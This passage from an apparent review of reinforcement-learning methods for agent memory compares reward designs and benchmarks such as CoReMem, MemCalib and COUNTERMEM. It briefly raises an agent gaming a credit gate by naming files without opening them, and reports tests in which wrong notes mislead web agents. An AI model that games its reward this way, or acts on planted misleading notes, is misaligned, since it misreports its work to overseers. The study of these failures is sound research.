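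Freezing the reader prevents it from learning to ignore the store and keeps its no-memory accuracy constant throughout training. A developer could therefore measure this accuracy once for each training question and discard the questions the reader can answer from an empty store. Neither paper describes doing this.

Leaving out known facts would matter most when the reader in use knows less than the reader in training. If a writer learned to leave out facts that a 32-billion-parameter reader knows, that reader would be unaffected, but a smaller one might need them. Ma and colleagues tested their trained writer with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, and the writer still outperformed two untrained ones. But GPT-4o-mini probably knows many of the same public facts, so a much weaker reader would be a better test.

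## Can training make it costly to ignore the memory, or to obey it blindly?

Better notes don't help an agent that ignores them, and an agent that trusts its notes completely will follow bad ones. A designer can try to correct both faults by varying the memory during training. If some rollouts have useful notes, some have none and some have notes from an unrelated task, both faults should lower the reward. *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents this way. The agents solved more tasks in fewer steps, but the evidence that training improved how they treat their memory is weak.

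### Right notes, no notes and misplaced notes

The agents work through a series of tasks in one software repository. Each task starts from the code that the previous one left. The agent also receives a note of at most ten lines, written at the end of the previous task, before anyone knew what the next one would be. In one example, an agent had changed a rule in a program that checks the style of Python code. Its note listed the file and lines it had changed and the command that tests the rule.

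Li and colleagues chose this format by experiment. They divided the records of finished tasks into seven parts, such as commands, test output and the agent's reasoning, then removed one part at a time and counted the steps the agent took in the next task. Removing the commands added a median of two steps, while removing the reasoning added none. The notes therefore consist mostly of what they call anchors, references to places in the code and to commands that run or test it.

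The program puts the whole note into the agent's input, so the agent can ignore the note but can't skip reading it. An agent that ignores a good note can find the same file by searching the repository again, so ignoring the note mostly adds extra steps.

For each training task, the agent makes eight attempts: four without a note, three with notes meant for that task, and one with a misplaced note from another repository. For the 27-billion-parameter agent, the reward for a rollout of $n$ steps is

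$$R = \begin{cases} 250 - n & \text{if it solves the task,} \\ 50f & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the share of the target tests that pass afterwards. The limit is 100 steps, so a success earns at least 150 and a failure at most 50. The agent can never gain by giving up early to save steps.

The estimated value of the notes is the difference between two averages from the same group:

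$$\hat{V} = \bar{R}_{\text{right notes}} - \bar{R}_{\text{no notes}}.$$

In a rollout with the right notes, every step receives $(R - \bar{R}_{\text{right notes}})/100$, which is ordinary credit for the outcome. A step that visibly uses the note also receives $\hat{V}/100$. In the other rollouts, every step receives $(R - \bar{R}_{\text{no notes}})/100$.

A gate limits the extra credit to steps that mention an anchor from the note that hasn't appeared earlier in the session. The anchor must also be one that none of the rollouts without notes reached in their first eight steps, which rules out things the agent would soon have found anyway. In the style-checker example, running the recorded test could earn extra credit, but opening the changed file might not.

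Here is a made-up group. The average reward is 150 with the right notes and 105 without notes, so $\hat{V}$ is 45.

| Rollout | Result | Reward | Credit for each step | Credit for steps that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes (two rollouts) | Solved in 40 steps | 210 | +1.05 | none pass |
| No notes (two rollouts) | Failed, no target tests pass | 0 | −1.05 | none pass |
| Right notes | Solved in 20 steps | 230 | +0.80 | +1.25 |
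| Right notes | Solved in 40 steps | 210 | +0.60 | +1.05 |
| Right notes | Failed, a fifth of target tests pass | 10 | −1.40 | −0.95 |
| Misplaced notes | Solved in 50 steps | 200 | +0.95 | not eligible |

The misplaced note may have wasted ten steps, but that lowers the credit by only 0.1, and the rollout still gets strong positive credit for solving the task. Training therefore penalises following a misplaced note only slightly unless it leads to failure. The extra credit also couldn't teach an agent to use the right notes if it ignored them in every rollout, because $\hat{V}$ would be close to zero on average and hardly any steps would pass the gate.

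### Why the extra credit can't go to every step

In *InfoMem*, subtracting the no-memory score had almost no effect because the score was the same for all the rollouts that GRPO compared. Li and colleagues show that their extra credit would also have no effect on memory use if every step received it.

Consider a single step at which the agent uses its note with probability $p$ and does something else with probability $1-p$. Training changes the log-probability of whatever the agent did, in proportion to the credit. If both actions receive the same extra credit $v$, the average push on $p$ is

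$$v\left[p\,\frac{d\log p}{dp} + (1-p)\,\frac{d\log(1-p)}{dp}\right] = v\,[1 - 1] = 0.$$

Suppose the agent uses its note 10% of the time. Each step that uses the note pushes $p$ up by $10v$, and each step without it pushes $p$ down by about $1.11v$. Steps without the note are nine times as common, so the pushes cancel on average. If only the steps that use the note receive the credit, the second push disappears and the average is $v$. Training then makes the agent use its notes more when their measured value is positive and less when it is negative.

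This push depends on the average value of the notes, not on whether a particular use helped. Suppose a note contains one reference that saves ten steps and another that wastes two. Steps using either one get the same positive extra credit, so only the ordinary outcome credit can discourage the bad reference. The gate also counts anchors in the agent's written reasoning, so an agent could earn credit by naming a file without opening it, much like the decorative citations in the Stanford project. There is no evidence that this happened in the 20 training updates.

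The gate also marks some steps by coincidence. In tests of the trained 27-billion-parameter agent, 3.46% of steps passed the gate when the agent had its own notes. Li and colleagues also applied the gate to sessions where the agent had no notes, as if it had received them, and 1.61% of steps passed. Nearly half of the marked steps may therefore be ones the agent would have taken anyway.

The value estimate is noisy too, since it compares three rollouts with four. The untrained agent's test results suggest that a note adds about 5 points of reward, or 0.05 after division by 100. A single group's estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 because of chance differences in which rollouts succeed. Averaging over the 160 groups drawn in training reduces the error to about 0.05, which is still as large as the value itself. Notes may have added more on the training tasks, but this rough calculation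 casts doubt on whether the extra credit had a precise effect.

### What changed in the 27-billion-parameter agent

The test has 96 tasks from repositories that the agents didn't see in training.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notes | 21.0% | 35.1 |
| Untrained, with notes | 23.4% | 31.8 |
| Trained, with notes | 25.7% | 29.2 |

The rise from 21.0% to 25.7% amounts to four or five tasks. The notes account for only about half of it, because they add 2.3 points to the trained agent's success rate. The rest comes from the agent having become better at coding, so training raised $p_0$, as it did with MemHarness. Without notes, the trained agent also solved 73.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software repairs, up from 69.2% before training.

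To test the effect of the extra credit, Li and colleagues trained another version with the same mixture of rollouts and the same penalty for steps, but without $\hat{V}$. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Untrained | Trained without extra credit | Trained with extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added to success by the right notes | 2.1 [0.4, 3.7] | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Steps added by misplaced notes | −0.1 [−1.7, 1.5] | 2.1 [0.4, 3.9] | 0.3 [−1.2, 2.1] |

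Misplaced notes didn't slow the untrained agent. They slowed the version trained without the extra credit by about two steps, even though one rollout in every training group had a misplaced note. So mixing the rollouts wasn't enough to prevent the delay. With the extra credit, the delay was again close to zero.

The two trained versions' intervals for these extra steps overlap considerably. The difference between them is 1.8 steps, with a margin of error of about 2.4 steps if they are treated as independent. Testing both on the same tasks may make the true margin narrower, but the intervals alone don't establish that the extra credit reduced the extra steps. The evidence for a larger benefit from the right notes is weaker still. The difference between 1.7 and 2.3 points is about half a task, and the untrained agent's figure alone has a margin of more than 1.5 points.

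These figures come close to measuring $\Delta V$, the change in what the memory adds. The notes added 2.1 points before training and 1.7 or 2.3 afterwards, so there is no sign that the agent learned to ignore them. But each version wrote its own notes for the test, so the contents of the store weren't fixed, and the intervals are wide enough to include a change of a point or two.

Li and colleagues also compared the full method with training that rewarded only solving the task, using the same mixture of rollouts. The full method took 2.0 fewer steps (interval from 4.1 fewer to 0.4 more), and its solve rate was 1.0 points higher (interval from −2.4 to +4.5). Its clearest advantage was in the agent's token use. In a smaller agent, with 9 billion parameters, adding the extra credit increased steps from 63.8 to 72.4, still far fewer than the untrained agent's 91.9.

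### Wrong notes do more harm than irrelevant ones

A misplaced note from another repository names files that don't exist in the current one, so an agent can often dismiss it. A note that is wrong about the current task is more dangerous. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) compares the two kinds using off-the-shelf models that operate websites. Its wrong notes refer to real items on the site but recommend an action that leads to failure, while its misplaced notes come from other tasks on the same site.

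The table shows results on their 231 constructed tasks, with the notes in view at every step. The last three columns give changes in percentage points from the success rate without notes.

| Model | Success without notes | Helpful notes | Misplaced notes | Wrong notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −2.6 | −9.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | +0.9 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | +1.3 | −21.2 |
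| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −1.7 | −26.0 |

Misplaced notes made little difference, but wrong notes cut every model's success rate to 7% or less. An agent can therefore pass a test with misplaced notes and still be very easy to mislead with wrong ones. Li and colleagues could make their training more demanding by adding notes about the right repository that give an outdated path or a test command that covers the wrong code.

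On a separate set of 77 web tasks, a language model judged whether each agent's first action followed the wrong note. Across five models, it did 63% to 72% of the time. In those cases, success fell by 2.1 points for the weakest model (interval −10.6 to +14.9) and by 25.5 points for the strongest (interval 11.8 to 39.2). The interval excluded zero for only two of the five models. Chen and colleagues selected tasks whose outcomes changed when they gave notes to one of the Qwen models, which may inflate the effects.

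The "trap" in the title is that stronger models follow wrong notes about as often as weaker ones but lose more successes by doing so. This is partly because they have more successes to lose, but they also lost a larger share of them, about half for the strongest model compared with 9% for the weakest.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mishra and Mishra, whose agent failed to act on up to 45% of the correct values it retrieved. But a model may follow instructions too readily and still neglect facts. The notes on web tasks were instructions for what to do next, whereas Mishra and Mishra's agent had to work out when a value from an old conversation applied.

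Warning Qwen3.5-27B to verify before acting reduced the harm from wrong notes by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful notes by 11.0 points. If every note is either helpful or wrong, the warning improves average success only when more than 39% of them are wrong.

Chen and colleagues had more success with an agent that first attempts the task without notes, then retries with helpful notes if it fails. On their constructed tasks, Qwen3.5-27B solved 53.7% this way, compared with 53.2% when it always had the notes. On the 77 web tasks, it solved 50.6% this way, compared with 41.6% when it always had the notes. The method requires a reliable way to detect failure and a task that the agent can safely restart, which is hard if it has already booked an appointment in the wrong city.

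A note can also mislead an agent when everything in it is true. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compares agents with and without memories of ordinary, harmless interactions. When the memories came from users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback, agents invented flaws in sound arguments and gave correct proofs too little credit. Checking whether a note is true wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's mistake is applying the note where it isn't relevant.

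### Counting over-use and under-use separately

An accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent neglects useful memories or applies irrelevant ones. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that counts the two errors separately. It has 15,000 questions about health, coding and everyday matters, each with a set of memories about the user. On average, each set contains about 16 separate facts, 13 of which the answer should ignore.

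One question asks which medical tests doctors recommend for a couple who haven't managed to conceive. That the user has been trying for three years should determine the advice (level 2). That she is 21 should have a limited influence (level 1). Her thesis on access to infertility treatment should have none (level 0), although it sounds relevant. If $\ell$ is the proper level for a fact and $\hat{\ell}$ the level in the model's answer, then the total over-use $O$ and under-use $U$ are

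$$O = \sum \max(\hat{\ell} - \ell,\, 0), \qquad U = \sum \max(\ell - \hat{\ell},\, 0).$$

All the memories are in the model's input, so it always processes them. It can still give a generic answer from its priors, which counts as under-use when a fact about the user should have changed the advice.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score of the untrained models compared, but it used every fact at the right level in only 28.4% of its answers. It overused at least one fact in 53.3% and underused at least one in 35.8%. Seven of the other eight models overused facts in at least 65% of their answers. Some of these errors may reflect the benchmark's strict conventions, such as requiring an answer to acknowledge the user's age.

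Cao and colleagues then trained three models. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 were as follows.

| Version | Every fact at the right level | At least one over-used | At least one under-used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.3% | 50.2% | 61.6% |
| After worked examples | 33.9% | 32.8% | 50.2% |
| Then GRPO | 52.2% | 35.8% | 19.4% |
| Then MemCalib-RL, their method | 67.9% | 23.5% | 12.3% |

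In all three models, GRPO greatly reduced under-use of the memory but slightly increased over-use. Cao and colleagues call this a calibration seesaw and attribute it to GRPO giving every token in an answer the same credit.

Their reward may also contribute. It averages the score within each level, so one irrelevant fact among 13 has little weight. Giving such a fact a limited influence lowers the reward by 2/13, or about 0.15, while ignoring the only fact that should determine the answer lowers it by 3. So when the model is uncertain whether a fact matters, it does better by using it. This is an inference from the formula, but it correctly predicts the direction of the shift in all three models.

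MemCalib-RL treats each combination of proper and actual level separately and directs the credit to particular tokens. To find them, the program removes the relevant facts $m$ from the memory $M$, keeps the answer fixed and calculates for each token

$$d_t = \log P(\text{token}_t \mid M) - \log P(\text{token}_t \mid M \text{ without } m).$$

A positive $d_t$ means the facts made the token more likely. If the model over-used the facts, most of the penalty goes to tokens with a positive $d_t$. If it under-used them, the penalty goes to tokens that the facts made less likely but the model wrote anyway. A quarter of the credit is still spread evenly over all the tokens in the answer.

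Li and colleagues tried a similar likelihood comparison in a pilot with 36 coding sessions, but it distinguished real use of a note no better than chance. This may be because an answer often states a fact about a patient directly, whereas a coding agent may run the same command with or without a note.

The improvement from MemCalib-RL is large, but the same language model provided the training rewards and the test scores. Rescoring with another model left the ranking of the methods almost unchanged. Cao and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter versions on 150 questions from another benchmark, RPEval, without further training. The share of answers that used every preference correctly was 19.8% for the original model, 14.7% after GRPO and 33.8% after MemCalib-RL. However, the share of preferences that the model wrongly left unused rose with every training method, from 3.5% to 8.8%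 in the case of MemCalib-RL, so a model that is balanced on one benchmark may not be balanced on another.

### Skipping as a skill

If agents follow irrelevant notes too readily, a memory system should sometimes hide those notes. In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) trained a separate network to decide when to hide them, leaving the language model unchanged.

The system's memory stores corrections that have passed a check. Suppose a database query for people aged at least 18 mistakenly uses "greater than 18". The system tries "greater than or equal to 18" on the same data, confirms that the result improves, and stores the correction with the conditions for using it. The same correction would introduce an error into a later query for people strictly older than 18.

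On a new task, the language model first drafts an action. A search finds up to three suitable records, and the network either picks one to revise the draft or skips them all. The network's reward increases when the agent completes the task and decreases with each check, failed attempt and token. The network learns to predict the total reward for each option, so it in effect estimates whether $p_1 - p_0$ exceeds $c$ for that decision. Unlike GRPO, this training doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in a group, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

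With the model gpt-oss-120b, COUNTERMEM raised scores by an average of 12.6 points across 12 benchmarks. In tests covering four subject areas and two models, agents with COUNTERMEM also used 7.7% to 42.0% fewer tokens than the same agents without it, not counting the training of the network. These gains come from both the quality of the records and the choice of when to use them, so they don't measure the benefit of skipping records alone. Pu and colleagues report that applying checked corrections to decisions they don't fit can reverse the gains, which supports making the choice case by case.

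Seeing the draft first helps because the network can skip a correction that the draft already includes. It would help less when a guess looks as plausible as a fact, as when a draft searches for dentists in London but the user lives in Leeds. A network for personal memories would have to learn that questions that depend on where the user lives need a look-up, however plausible the draft is.

### Paying for reads, charging for them and paying for their value

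Designers have used all three kinds of incentive. MemHarness gives a small bonus for reading, the Stanford project penalized each passage listed, and CoReMem rewards the measured value of the notes. The made-up cases below assume an agent that can choose whether to read, with a bonus or penalty of 0.1 and no other penalty.

| Question | Accuracy gained by reading | Bonus for reading | Charge for reading | Credit for measured value |
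|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0 | Reads | Skips | No push |
| Home of a famous novelist | +0.05 | Reads | Skips | Pushes towards reading |
| Name of the user's landlord | +0.90 | Reads | Reads | Pushes strongly towards reading |
| A topic with a slightly misleading entry | −0.05 | Reads | Skips | Pushes away from reading |

A bonus for reading the memory also rewards reads that contribute nothing to the answer. The agent can earn it by fetching an entry and then answering from its priors, and it has a reason to keep reading even when the memory makes its answers slightly worse. A bonus could still be useful early in training if the agent almost never reads, since it would otherwise have few successful reads to learn from, but the designer would need to remove it later.

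As the earlier inequality shows, a penalty for reading memory encourages the agent to skip reading, or just to cite less if the program measures reading by counting citations. The penalty makes more sense when reading takes significant time or compute and the training questions resemble those the agent will get in use.

Crediting memory reads by their measured benefit rewards those that help and penalises those that hurt, so it doesn't reward useless reads on average or discourage slightly useful ones. But it requires rollouts without the memory, which make up half of each group in CoReMem, and a way to recognise which steps used the memory. The agent may learn to pass that test by mentioning its notes. Unrepresentative training questions also remain a problem. If the agent can answer most of them from priors, the measured benefit will be close to zero, and the agent will get little encouragement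 to read the memory on the questions where it needs to.

CoReMem combines this credit with a small penalty: each step lowers the reward for a solved task by one point. Li and colleagues divide by a fixed 100 instead of the group's standard deviation, so an extra step spent checking the notes lowers a successful rollout's credit by only about 0.01, even if all eight rollouts solve the task.
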